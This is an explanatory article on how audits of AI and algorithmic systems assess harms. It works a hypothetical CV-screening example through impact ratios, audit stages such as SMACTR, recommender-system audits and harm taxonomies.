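# Scored Harm Assessment in Audits of AI and Algorithmic Systems

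## What does an algorithmic audit do, and what does a harm assessment add?

In an algorithmic audit, auditors check an algorithmic system, and how people build and use it, against stated expectations and report their findings. The system may be a machine-learning model, a set of hand-written rules, or a larger product that contains a model. The expectations may come from a statute, a technical standard, or the seller's promises. A harm assessment is a written list of potential harms to named groups of people, with a rating for each harm on a defined scale and reasons for the rating. An audit can include a harm assessment, but many don't.

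Researchers disagree about how much the word "audit" should cover. Birhane and colleagues, in *AI auditing* (2024), define it as any independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as the aim. Others build harm into the definition. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a review of 62 audit studies, defined an audit as an empirical study of a public algorithmic system for potentially problematic behaviour, and counted behaviour as problematic when it causes harm or could. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) adopts a definition of an audit as an assessment of an algorithm's negative impact on the rights and interests of the people it affects. Under the first definition, an auditor could complete an audit by confirming that a product meets the terms of its sales contract, without identifying anyone the product might hurt. The first definition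 is more useful for this subject because it separates comparing a system with an expectation from finding out who suffers from it.

Harm means an injury or loss to people or to things they value. Bandy takes examples from the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional society for computing: unjustified physical or mental injury, destruction or disclosure of information, and damage to property, reputation or the environment. Losing a chance at a job is also a harm. Severity is how bad a harm would be for those who suffer it. Likelihood is how probable or frequent the harm is expected to be in a stated setting and period. A harm can be severe but unlikely, such as a wrongful arrest caused by a face-recognition error, which is terrible for the person arrested but rare among the people scanned. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

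### Two terms, four activities

Much of the confusion about audits arises because people use the word "audit" for different kinds of work. *Examining the Black Box*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, sorts the field into four approaches, two called audits and two called impact assessments.

| Approach | What it looks at | When | Who usually does it | Example |
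|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | One specific suspicion of bias, tested on inputs and outputs | After launch | Researchers, journalists, data scientists | Gender Shades, a test of commercial face-analysis systems |
| Regulatory inspection | A whole system's compliance with rules or norms | After launch, sometimes continuously | Regulators, auditing and compliance professionals | The UK data-protection regulator's draft AI auditing framework |
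| Algorithmic risk assessment | Possible effects on society | Before launch, sometimes continuing | The system's creators or buyers | Canada's algorithmic impact assessment |
| Algorithmic impact evaluation | Effects on the people subject to the system | After launch | Researchers, policymakers | Stanford's study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |

The categories overlap. A company can run a bias audit on its own product, and an inspector can use one alongside other tools. Still, the table shows why two people can agree that a system "needs an audit" and have quite different work in mind.

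### Three ways to examine a CV-screening tool

Suppose a chain of shops buys software that gives each CV for a store-manager job a score from 0 to 100 and forwards those scoring above 60 to a recruiter. No person reads the rest.

A bias test measures whether a system's results or errors differ between groups of people. Of 100 women who apply to the chain, 30 pass the screen. Of 100 men, 50 do. The usual way to compare them is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

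impact ratio for women = (30 ÷ 100) ÷ (50 ÷ 100) = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60

New York City requires the same calculation for hiring tools, according to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). The rule text in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* allows a version based on scores instead of pass rates.

US federal guidance has used the four-fifths rule as a benchmark for this ratio since 1978. Under the text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The chain's ratio is 0.60, and 40 women would have had to pass for it to reach 0.80. Smaller gaps can also count as adverse impact when they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger gaps may not when they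 are based on small numbers. With 200 applicants, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the chain's less than 1% of the time. If only ten women and ten men had applied, and three women and five men had passed, the ratio would still be 0.60, but the auditor would have learned almost nothing from it.

The benchmark lost legal support in 2026. A June 9 Justice Department opinion concluded that the guidelines containing it are unlawful and unconstitutional, and the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed them from its regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind them as well. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. These actions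 do not repeal the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination, so auditors still have reason to compute the ratio, though the legal meaning of the 0.80 threshold is now less settled.

If the auditor reports only the 0.60, the chain learns that women pass less often, but not why, whether the women it rejected were qualified, how the rejection affected them, or how applicants fared in groups the audit did not compare, such as people with disabilities. A bias audit needs a concrete hypothesis, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, so one that tests for gender bias and finds none leaves other kinds of discrimination untested.

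Even on gender, an audit's findings depend heavily on which stages of hiring it measures. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found no significant disparity overall, as women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired. Following candidates stage by stage, it found five disparities that the overall figures did not show, including a ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and pay gaps within 15 of 20 sectors. Under the "bottom line" provision of the US federal guidelines, agencies do not usually expect an employer to examine the separate steps of a selection process if the overall result shows no adverse impact.

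Disparities of the same size can differ in importance. A ratio of 0.60 could describe who gets an interview or who sees an advertisement for running shoes. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) investigates how size relates to importance by comparing disparities with the cases that people would prioritize.

Documentation review, an inspection of the records of a system's purpose, data, design, testing and oversight, can help explain a disparity. One standard record is the model card, which *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander and Axente, 2021) describes as a document giving basic information about a system's properties and limitations. A datasheet records who gathered a dataset, from whom and how, and which uses it does and does not suit. Suppose the vendor's model card shows that the developers trained the tool on ten years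 of clients' hiring decisions and tested its accuracy overall, but never for women separately. Suppose also that the datasheet shows that four in five of the people hired in those years were men, and that gaps between jobs were among the inputs. The auditor now has a plausible explanation for the 0.60. If women who apply are more likely than men to have taken career breaks, and managers used to hold breaks against applicants, the software would reproduce that pattern.

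The auditor still has no evidence from the people the system affects. Records cover what developers did and thought to write down, so a vendor that never asked how a rejection harms an applicant will have no record of that harm.

An impact assessment, a study of a system's expected effects on people, comes closer. The organisation that builds or uses the system usually writes it, normally before launch, and ideally revises it afterwards. A Canadian directive in force since April 2020 requires the officials responsible for automated decision systems to complete an online questionnaire about the project's motives, the stakes of the decisions, the vulnerability of the people served and the type of technology. The answers determine the system's risk level, which brings further requirements. The shop chain might arrive at "moderate" on a similar questionnaire, because the tool affects livelihoods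 but a recruiter makes the final choice. That single level does not distinguish an applicant who wastes an afternoon from one who stays unemployed for a year. The chain also has an interest in a low rating, and before launch there are no results from real use to contradict one.

Studies done after a system's launch measure results, but may not cover what an injured person would want to know. A Stanford evaluation of Allegheny County's child-welfare tool compared outcomes before and after its introduction. It found moderately better accuracy in the cases that staff chose to investigate, slightly worse accuracy in those they screened out, and no large or consistent differences between racial groups. Those averages give little information about how badly an error harms the family involved.

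### One entry of a harm assessment

A harm assessment starts with the people affected and works back to the system. Before it can rate harms, it needs scales for severity and likelihood. In the shop chain example, low severity means an inconvenience that a person can put right within days, medium means a loss of income or opportunity lasting months, and high means a permanent or nearly permanent loss. Low likelihood means the harm affects fewer than 1 in 100 members of the group in a hiring round, medium means 1 to 10 in 100, and high means more than 10 in 100.

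It also needs evidence, and real cases can supply some. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites journalist Jeffrey Dastin's 2018 report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's". It also cites Wilson and Caliskan (2024), who found that CV screening with language models reproduces many of the gender and race disparities of older hiring software. Such cases make the suspected cause less speculative, though they do not prove anything about the chain's tool.

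| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Group | Women applying for store-manager jobs, above all those whose CVs show a career break |
| Harm | A qualified applicant misses an interview, and with it her chance at the job |
| Cause | The tool gives lower scores to CVs with gaps between jobs, a pattern in the hiring decisions used to train it |
| Severity | Medium |
| Likelihood | High: about 20 in 100 women per hiring round |
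| Reasons | A missed interview can cost an unemployed applicant months of pay, though other shops are hiring. Women pass at 30 in 100 and men at 50, so if both groups are equally qualified, 20 women in 100 lose a place |
| Evidence | Bias test on 200 applications; the vendor's model card and datasheet; interviews with 12 rejected applicants; the Amazon case |
| Safeguard | A recruiter rereads every rejected CV that shows a career break. In a trial, this restored 12 of the 20 women |
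| Residual risk | Severity medium, likelihood medium: about 8 in 100 |

The likelihood depends on the assumption that the women and men who apply are equally qualified, which the bias test cannot establish. But the entry states this assumption, so a critic can find it. The wording of the harm matters just as much. If the assessor had written "loses the job" and the recruiter hires one in five interviewees, the likelihood before safeguards would drop from 20 in 100 to about 4 in 100, while the severity might well go up a step.

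With the safeguard restoring 12 women, 42 in 100 pass, and if the men's rate stays at 50, the impact ratio rises to 0.84, above the federal benchmark. An auditor who ran only the bias test might stop there, even though eight women in every hundred would still be missing interviews. The harm assessment records that remaining harm.

### Who does the assessing

Definitions of an independent audit differ. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, separate internal from external audits by conflict of interest. An internal audit is a self-assessment by the auditee, the organisation whose system is under audit, or by contractors without robust safeguards against such conflicts. Independent outsiders conduct an external audit, and the auditee may pay them if rigorous safeguards are in place, as in financial auditing. *Outsider Oversight* (2022)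 is stricter and reserves "external" for parties with no employment or contractual ties to the target, which may rule out a consultant on the company's payroll. Birhane and colleagues require only that the assessor be operationally distinct from the team that engineered the system, a test the vendor's own compliance department could meet. Because of these differences, a reader who sees "independent audit" on a report should find out who paid for it and under what rules.

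Internal auditors have a large advantage in access. Raji and colleagues argue in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that insiders can examine internal processes, while outsiders may have access only to a model's outputs. But according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the public and other outside parties do not see internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. Raji and colleagues regard internal and external audits as complementary, with the internal team producing documents that outsiders can later use.

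Lam and colleagues want external auditors to have formal access to the system. Following earlier work, they don't count outside investigations without that access as audits in the conventional sense. This use of the term is defensible, but it excludes some influential work. Gender Shades tested three companies' face-analysis systems from the outside and found that they misclassified darker-skinned women most often. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that error rates for that group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4% when researchers repeated the test a year later.

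An external auditor with access can then use direct assessment or indirect verification. In a direct assessment, the auditor carries out the tests or the harm assessment, which for the shop chain would mean running the 200 CVs through the tool and talking to rejected applicants. In an indirect verification, the chain does this work and the auditor checks its quality and evidence, perhaps by watching staff recompute the 0.60 or by asking whoever wrote "medium" to justify it. Lam and colleagues grant that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping, but they base their own procedure on verification. They argue that it works better for organisations that run dozens or hundreds of algorithms, and that auditors who have done the testing themselves may find it harder to judge impartially how rigorous it was.

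The argument from distance works well for calculations, which a second person can repeat, but is weaker for lists of harms. An auditor checking the chain's entry on career breaks can see whether the reasoning holds, but may never notice that the chain has no entry for applicants with disabilities unless they look for harms independently.

### A verdict or an open-ended list

Lam and colleagues also argue, more fundamentally, that an effective external audit has to determine an outcome, such as pass or fail, so that regulators, customers and the public can act on it. They distinguish this from a risk or impact assessment, which has an open-ended output, such as a prioritised list of risks with justifications. The chain's entry lists both the harm and the residual likelihood as medium, but nothing in it determines whether the tool passes, and somebody could always add another row.

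Mökander and Axente draw the boundary differently. Their version of auditing can include both compliance assurance, which means comparing a system with an existing set of standards, and risk assurance, which means asking open-ended questions about how the system works. But they write about voluntary audits, where a company wants to learn about its own systems and can do so without a verdict. A regulator needs a verdict to decide whether the chain may keep using its tool.

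*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, warns of "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. It cites research on hiring audits that may satisfy the law while assessing bias incompletely. The chain's 0.84 could lend its system credibility in the same way. A scored assessment can still serve an audit if the auditor's verdict concerns the assessment itself: whether the auditee named the affected groups, gave reasons for each rating and can produce the evidence. Alternatively, whoever sets the audit's expectations can decide in advance the highest rating any harm may have after safeguards, so that the list of rated harms yields a pass or a fail.

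## At what stage of an audit are harms assessed?

Auditors generally need to assess a harm more than once, because they tend to judge severity early in an audit and likelihood late. The entry on career breaks for the shop chain's CV tool lists both together. But an assessor can judge how bad a missed interview would be before anyone switches the software on, by talking to applicants and reading about unemployment. Finding out how often the tool causes one mostly requires testing. Auditors can't test everything, so they can also use the early severity judgments to choose what to test.

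Ojewale and colleagues interviewed experts, reviewed 435 tools for auditors and divided the audit process into seven stages, according to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025). The first stage is "harms discovery", in which auditors establish that there is an AI system to examine and what harm it could do. Raji and colleagues describe in more detail who does what after that.

### Five stages inside a company

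*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* describes SMACTR, a framework for internal audits before launch. It is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is any document that the work produces or relies on.

| Stage | What happens about harm | Main documents | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors ask who the system is likely to affect and how, look at similar systems elsewhere, and make a first judgment of severity | Ethical review of the use case; social impact assessment | Auditors, working from the product team's requirements and statement of principles |
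| Mapping | Auditors interview staff, list ways the system could fail, and rank them for testing | Map of the staff involved; interview findings; first failure analysis | Auditors, drawing on engineers and product staff |
| Artifact collection | Auditors check that the expected records exist and look in them for further risks | Checklist; model cards and datasheets | Auditors write the checklist, and the product team supplies the records |
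| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail and estimate how likely each failure is | Test results; ethical risk analysis chart | Auditors |
| Reflection | Auditors revise the risk analysis and compare it with the company's principles | Final risk analysis; mitigation plan; summary report | Auditors, except for the plan, which they write with the engineers |

At the scoping stage, auditors hardly interact with the system and rely on people's judgment, so it matters a lot whose judgment they get. Raji and colleagues want the ethical review to include independent experts and members of marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. They also suggest asking reviewers, after they give a first opinion, whether they might later regret it.

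Severity is first judged in the social impact assessment. During mapping, the auditors begin a failure mode and effects analysis, a safety engineer's method of listing how a design could fail and what would follow. They rank the failures and use the ranking to decide what to test. After testing, they chart each risk as high, mid or low, based on its likelihood and severity. They estimate likelihood from how often the failure occurred in the tests, and carry severity over from the impact assessment and the interviews. Raji and colleagues call the combined rating a "severity indication", although it also includes likelihood. A risk's rating can therefore rise after testing even if the severity judgment hasn't changed.

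The tests are weaker evidence of likelihood than they seem because they are adversarial, meaning that the auditors pick inputs they expect to cause trouble. If a camera's smile detector fails on 20 of the 50 hardest photographs they can find, it won't necessarily fail for 40% of customers. To estimate the failure rate for customers, the auditors would need to know how common such faces are among them, or run another test on an ordinary sample.

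### The photo booth and the child abuse screening tool

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two invented clients of Company X, an imaginary consulting firm whose five AI principles are transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy. Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc. runs photo booths and wants the cameras to take a picture when a customer smiles. The other client wants software to screen for child abuse, similar to real tools such as Allegheny County's.

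At scoping, the worst harm the auditors foresee from the booth is inconvenience or a customer feeling left out. If the screening tool works badly, a child could die or a family could lose a child to care.

During mapping, the auditors find that the booth is less simple than it seemed, because its camera will fail more often for some people than for others, including autistic people, people from cultures with different norms about smiling, and people who want a different sort of picture. For the screening tool, they work out what each kind of error would do. A false positive, where the tool wrongly flags a family, adds to the staff's overwhelming workload and may split up a family that could have recovered. A false negative, where it misses real abuse, may leave a child injured or dead. Which error to avoid most is a question of values that the client can't answer from an accuracy figure.

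Records also help auditors identify possible harms, at least for the booth. Its model card lists treating a smile as proof of happiness as a possible misuse. The developers built the detector with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The datasheet shows that women and men are roughly balanced (58.1% and 42%), but 77.8% of the people are 45 or younger and about 86% fall into one of two skin-tone groups. An auditor who reads this has a reason to test the camera on older customers, whom nobody had mentioned at the mapping stage.

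The tests then depend on the client's system. For the booth, the auditors might try altered images meant to confuse the detector. For the screening tool, they would run a varied set of profiles and change details that correlate with race or income, to see if the model has learned to associate these with abuse. Both systems raise privacy risks, since the booth uses faces and the screening tool uses children's records. The booth also turns out to work worse for some groups, which puts the justice principle at risk even though the worst case was initially assessed as mild annoyance.

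The paper gives no test figures for the booth, but hypothetical ones show how testing could change a rating. Suppose the auditors first rate "the camera doesn't fire" as low severity and expect it to be rare. They then test the booth on an ordinary sample of customers, and it fails for 2 in 100 people overall but 30 in 100 autistic people. The rating stays low for most customers. For autistic customers, the likelihood is now high, and the auditors have reason to reconsider severity too, because regularly excluding someone over how their face moves is a more serious harm than a spoiled photograph. They would do best to split the entry in two, with one rating for autistic customers and another for everyone else.

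In the reflection stage, Company X could approve the booth with conditions. It might retrain the detector on more varied faces, treat a smile as a pose instead of a sign of feeling, leave the smile trigger off until the customer opts in, and explain how it stores face data. It might stall or cancel the screening tool while it considers whether the project is ethical at all and whether its team could put the necessary safeguards in place.

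The difference is due to the severity of the harms and also to the available fixes. With the smile trigger off by default, a customer whose smile the camera can't detect still gets a photograph, but there is no such fallback for a child whom the screening tool misses. If the client lowers the tool's threshold so that it misses fewer children, it will wrongly flag more families, so reducing one severe harm increases another unless the model improves.

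Neither decision follows automatically from the chart. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close the error rates must be, and suggest that people working on ethics could set a tolerable level of risk, as safety engineers usually do.

Both clients are hypothetical, so the examples show that the procedure is feasible but not that it is effective. The booth's audit includes filled-in templates for most of the documents, but no experimental results, interview transcripts or summary report. The booth never launched, so nobody can check whether the audit missed a harm. Evidence from real companies is scarce partly because, as *Can AI be Auditable?* points out, companies that audit thoroughly before launch often fix problems before the public hears of them. Outsiders can then find it hard to tell whether the audit worked or the company was lucky.

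### Letting the harm choose the bias test

Hasan, Brown and colleagues (2022) spent four years assessing systems for clients, and they base *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* on their work for the consultancy BABL AI. Confidentiality agreements prevent them from describing any client's case, so their examples are illustrations, although they say the central features come from real assessments.

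The auditors list all the harms before ranking any of them. They read academic and press reports about similar technology, talk to users, designers, support staff and others, and write down every harm they can think of, however unlikely. This order makes it harder for someone to dismiss a harm before anybody has thought about it properly.

Hasan and colleagues rank the harms by multiplying the magnitude of each by its likelihood, then do the same for the closest alternative without AI. A self-driving car might hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers, which would make physical harm a lower priority. But if the people it hits are disproportionately people of colour, they would still count the harm as significant. They also ask which feature of the product drives each risk and how essential that feature is to the product, since a client can sometimes remove it.

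The risk assessment then guides the bias test. At the start, the team and the client agree which algorithms and data to examine and make a best guess at the right metrics. After the risk assessment, they reconsider these choices and may add tests for risks they hadn't expected. Then they settle the scope and start testing.

The shop chain shows why this order makes sense. The harm on its list is that a qualified applicant misses an interview. The impact ratio of 0.60 doesn't measure that, since it ignores qualifications. The false-negative rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects, is much closer. Suppose that 50 of the 100 women and 50 of the 100 men are qualified, and that the tool passes only qualified people:

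false-negative rate for women = (50 − 30) ÷ 50 = 40%

false-negative rate for men = (50 − 50) ÷ 50 = 0%

Suppose instead that only 30 of the women are qualified. The tool still passes 30 women and 50 men, and the impact ratio is still 0.60, but the false-negative rate is zero for both groups, so no qualified woman has missed an interview. An auditor who starts from the harm would know to look for this difference. They would also need an independent way to decide who is qualified, which Hasan and colleagues admit is "no trivial matter". For engineering or medical jobs, where a bad hire could hurt people, the auditor would worry more about false positives.

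The same goes for the test data. Ideally the team would use real CVs from likely applicants who have stated their race and gender. Small vendors often don't have these, so the team has to write synthetic CVs that target the failures that seem most worrying. For the chain, these could be pairs of CVs that differ only by a career break.

The bias assessment also informs the ranking, which Hasan and colleagues say they cannot complete without it. They compare the test results with what users report, and sometimes conclude that the harm comes from anxiety or misunderstanding about the tool. In those cases, the client should explain the tool better instead of changing the model.

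This feedback is in some tension with the team's wish for independence. The team doesn't change the scope once the client has agreed to it, and fixes the test data before starting, because adding or removing a few records from a small dataset can alter the result. These rules are sensible for a consultant paid by the client. But if testing reveals a harm that nobody listed, the team can add it to the ranking and still be unable to test for it under the agreed scope. The team gives no figures on how often a test changed a ranking, so its own account is the only evidence for the feedback.

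### Starting from a scenario

The procedures above depend on the company's cooperation. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) proposes one that outsiders can also use. A recommender system is the software that selects what each user of a platform sees. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks" from such software, including serious harm to mental well-being. Such a risk is too vague to test directly, so the process has four steps: plan the audit, define and rank scenarios, choose and carry out measurements, and evaluate the results.

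When planning, auditors work out what the company is trying to maximise, who uses the platform, and which of its recommenders to examine. They also bring in users, researchers and representatives of the groups at risk. They then write scenarios, each naming the person or group affected, their relevant characteristics, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider effect on society. In one example, TikTok's "For You" feed shows a young adult in a personal crisis too many videos about self-harm, which may worsen a general mental health crisis among young adults.

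Meßmer and Degeling reject the multiplication that Hasan and colleagues use. They think that putting a number on damage to someone's self-esteem is too subjective and "even borderline cynical", and that nobody can determine the likelihood of such harms objectively. Their auditors sort scenarios into "high" and "normal" priority by how many people could suffer, whether anyone could reverse or remedy the harm, and whether the platform already has safeguards. There is no "low" priority because the scenarios concern things like fundamental rights.

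For example, they give high priority to a user swallowing a poisonous fake medicine that the recommender promoted. Few people may do this, but the harm is irreversible. They give normal priority to advertisements that make people insecure about their bodies, reasoning that other media do the same, though the priority could be high on a fashion platform. This seems a bit odd as a judgment of severity, since an advertisement hurts its viewer just as much when magazines carry similar ones. It makes more sense as an estimate of how much harm the platform adds, much like the comparison with an AI-free alternative.

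Next, the auditors rank the possible measurements by how much of the scenario each could detect and how difficult it would be. For the self-harm scenario, they could collect search results for 30 days, which would show how much of this content exists but not whether the recommender promotes it. They could have automated accounts pose as people aged 18 to 25 and scroll for an hour a day. This would show what the recommender promotes but little about whether it hurts anyone. Or they could survey 1,000 users, who can describe the harm but not what the algorithm did. Meßmer and Degeling think the search results and the survey might be enough together. Given the limits they describe, though, neither would show what the recommender promotes, so the automated accounts seem hard to leave out.

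At the end of the audit, the auditors discuss how far the results confirm that the platform contributes to the harm, and write an opinion. A repeat audit is likely to mislead them if they count the wrong thing. For example, if a platform bans certain hashtags about self-harm, a count of those hashtags will fall, even though users may have moved to new ones.

Meßmer and Degeling tried the process on TikTok with three colleagues, as reported in *TikTok's Impact on Consumer Rights* (Hohlfeld, Hess and colleagues, 2024). They chose a scenario in which users aged 18 to 25 in Germany see misleading advertisements in the feed, then overspend or run into hidden costs and lose trust in consumer protection. This choice determined much of the design. They left out minors, who come under partly different laws and have less access to credit cards. They combined a representative survey with semi-automated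 tests of the app to study both people's experiences and the behaviour of the feed.

About 39% of the videos in the tested feeds were promotional, and only around half of these were paid advertisements. In the survey, 35% of TikTok users had bought something after seeing it there. Of these buyers, 71% were satisfied with their purchases, but 62% had had at least one bad experience, 28% had overspent because of unclear prices, and 16% had fallen into debt. These figures suggest that shopping through TikTok had put roughly 6 in 100 young users into debt (0.35 × 0.16 = 0.056). Men reported financial harm more often than women (44% against 29%), a difference that the scenario didn't include.

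Hohlfeld and colleagues nevertheless rated the risk to consumer protection as "normal", because problems were only slightly more common than in online shopping generally. They added that the foreseeable harm would be high without countermeasures. The rating depended heavily on the comparison with online shopping, and someone who looked only at the debt figure might have rated the risk differently.

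### Two audits from 2026

More recent auditors have used parts of these sequences. *D3.1 Audit scenario co-creation methods* (2026), from the Slovak research institute KInIT, describes an "audit scenario" as an experimental set-up consisting of a question, a platform, simulated users, their actions, the measurements and a timetable. The set-up does not include a harm rating, but concern about a particular harm shaped one of the audits that KInIT describes, which tested whether TikTok targets advertising at minors.

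EU law bans profiling-based advertising to minors because adolescents find it harder to recognise and resist commercial persuasion. The researchers created pairs of accounts, one for a minor and one for an adult, with the same interests. They examined formal advertisements and both labelled and unlabelled influencer promotions, which can persuade teenagers just as well. TikTok appeared to comply with the ban for formal advertisements. However, the influencer promotions shown to minors matched their interests more closely than formal advertisements matched those of adults, and the unlabelled promotions matched most closely. If the researchers had tested only what the law counts as an advertisement, they would have concluded that TikTok complied.

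Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, show how much of SMACTR's mapping and artifact collection stages an outsider can do. The social media company X has published much of its recommender's code, about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer started from the components that X describes as active or recently changed, and traced each one back from the user's timeline. In 13 places, the running code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. They liken this inventory to what those stages would yield without access to engineers or undisclosed settings.

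Such gaps affect any later rating. For instance, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by a default factor of 0.75, but X can override that number in the live system. An auditor who worries that the feed spreads harmful posts from strangers can read the rule but can't tell from the code how strongly X applies it.

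## Which harms go on the list, and who could suffer them?

Leaving a harm off the list damages an assessment more than scoring it badly, because nobody rates or tests for a missing harm and readers have no entry to dispute. If the shop chain rates missed interviews "low" instead of "medium", anyone who reads the entry can still see the reasons and object.

Assessors can take a list of harms from the research literature, ask the people who might be hurt, or look up what has already gone wrong with similar systems. These sources have different gaps, so combining them usually helps.

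### Borrowing a list

A harm taxonomy sorts types of harm into classes. By the March 2026 version of its review, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) had collected 74 documents that classify AI risks. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) notes that there are now so many taxonomies that researchers write meta-studies to combine them.

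*Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviews 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorts the harms into five classes. The last column of the table below applies these classes to the CV-screening tool.

| Class | What it covers | Possible entry for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning or erasing social groups | The tool treats years spent raising children as a sign of low commitment |
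| Allocative | Loss of opportunities or money | A qualified woman misses an interview |
| Quality of service | A product that works worse for some people or costs them more effort | The tool misreads CVs from abroad, so those applicants have to rewrite them |
| Interpersonal | Loss of control, privacy, health or safety, including abuse by other people | The tool infers an illness from a gap in dates |
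| Societal | Damage to culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Every large shop in town buys the same tool, and the same people can't get retail work anywhere |

The chain's list so far contains only the allocative harm, so even this short exercise suggests four more. But Shelby and colleagues drew mostly on academic work with a Eurocentric outlook and left out what community groups have written. They discussed drafts with product managers, engineers, researchers and ethicists, who build or study such systems. They also warn that any structured list can narrow its users' imagination. An assessor given five categories may well stop after finding one harm for each.

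The CSET AI Harm Framework is more useful for checking an entry than for thinking of one. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) developed it in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), after the centre had annotated about 100 incidents. An AI harm needs four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experiences, an AI system, and a direct link between the event or issue and the system's behaviour. A harm event has already happened, while a harm issue reasonably could happen but hasn't yet, so everything on the chain's list is an issue before launch.

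The direct link is a strict condition, because it requires that the harm would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. A driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had not set the brakes after maintenance, so Hoffmann and Frase don't count the crash. They do count the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because its model struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians. The condition makes sense for counting incidents but seems too narrow for an audit. If the chain's recruiters stop rereading CVs with career breaks, the way the chain uses the tool will harm applicants, and that harm belongs on the list even if the software works as designed.

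The framework also separates tangible harm, such as injury or lost money, from intangible harm, such as distress or unequal treatment. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and it was debatable whether anyone had been harmed or merely disappointed. An assessor who lists only the harms everyone agrees on will leave out intangible ones first. Hasan and colleagues avoid this by listing all the harms before ranking them.

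The largest collection of AI risks is the repository that Slattery and colleagues maintain at MIT. According to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), it began with about 770 risk categories in August 2024. It reached version 4 in December 2025 and now holds 1,725 entries, many of them versions of the same risk from different documents. The team sorts the entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The source documents cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range of 1 to 20. An assessor who adopts a single published framework will therefore typically start without two-thirds of the subdomains.

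Slattery and colleagues suggest using the subdomains as a checklist. An assessor of the CV tool could quickly dismiss weapons development but would need more time for lack of transparency, because applicants who can't find out why they were rejected can't correct a mistake. Some subdomains, such as "lack of capability or robustness", are causes rather than harms, so the assessor still has to work out who gets hurt. The audit firm Eticas avoids this mixture by listing risks separately from the mechanisms behind them. The repository also excludes frameworks for a single sector, so an assessor would have to look elsewhere for a list specific to hiring.

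*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) is more detailed, with at least 66 types of harm in 11 categories. It separately lists who or what can suffer harm, from living and dead individuals through groups, institutions, animals and ecosystems to abstractions such as trust in the courts. An assessor first matches each known harm to its types, then checks whether any of the remaining types also applies. In the paper's example, a university uses AI to grade essays. Standard checks cover data quality, bias and security. The taxonomy adds students' loss of agency, stress from unexplained judgments, and declining trust in the university's credentials.

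The backward pass is a good idea, but the evidence for this taxonomy is weak. Khan and Prithula report that it covers every harm in a collection of more than 1,500 incidents, and they also tried it on 16 works of science fiction. But categories as broad as "social, cultural and political harm" would cover nearly anything. A better test would be whether assessors who use the taxonomy find more real harms than those who don't.

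### A row for each group

Few taxonomies start from the actual effects of systems on people, according to the survey in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024). The Ethical Matrix, which Cathy O'Neil's audit firm, ORCAA, adapted from a bioethics tool and describes in *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), starts with the people. Each row is a group with a stake in the system, including its builders and buyers, and a group gets separate rows if its members have different concerns. The auditors explain the system in simple terms to representatives of each group, ask how it could fail or benefit them, and use the answers as the columns.

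The auditors then colour the cells. Red means that the group could suffer grave harm or that the system breaks a hard constraint, such as a law. Yellow means that the system raises some ethical concern, and green means that it serves the group's aims without raising any. ORCAA says the colours reflect "severity", but it bases them on how likely the harm is and how many people it would affect, as well as how badly they would be hurt, so a colour is closer to an overall priority.

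For the CV tool, a small matrix might look like this:

| | A qualified applicant misses an interview | Applicants never learn why they failed | The tool infers private facts | Recruiters read fewer CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with career breaks | Red: possible sex discrimination | Yellow | Yellow: pregnancy | Yellow: nobody notices the error |
| Applicants with disabilities | Red for now: possible discrimination, not yet tested | Yellow | Red: a health condition could count against them | Yellow: nobody notices the error |
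| Other applicants | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Green: faster replies |
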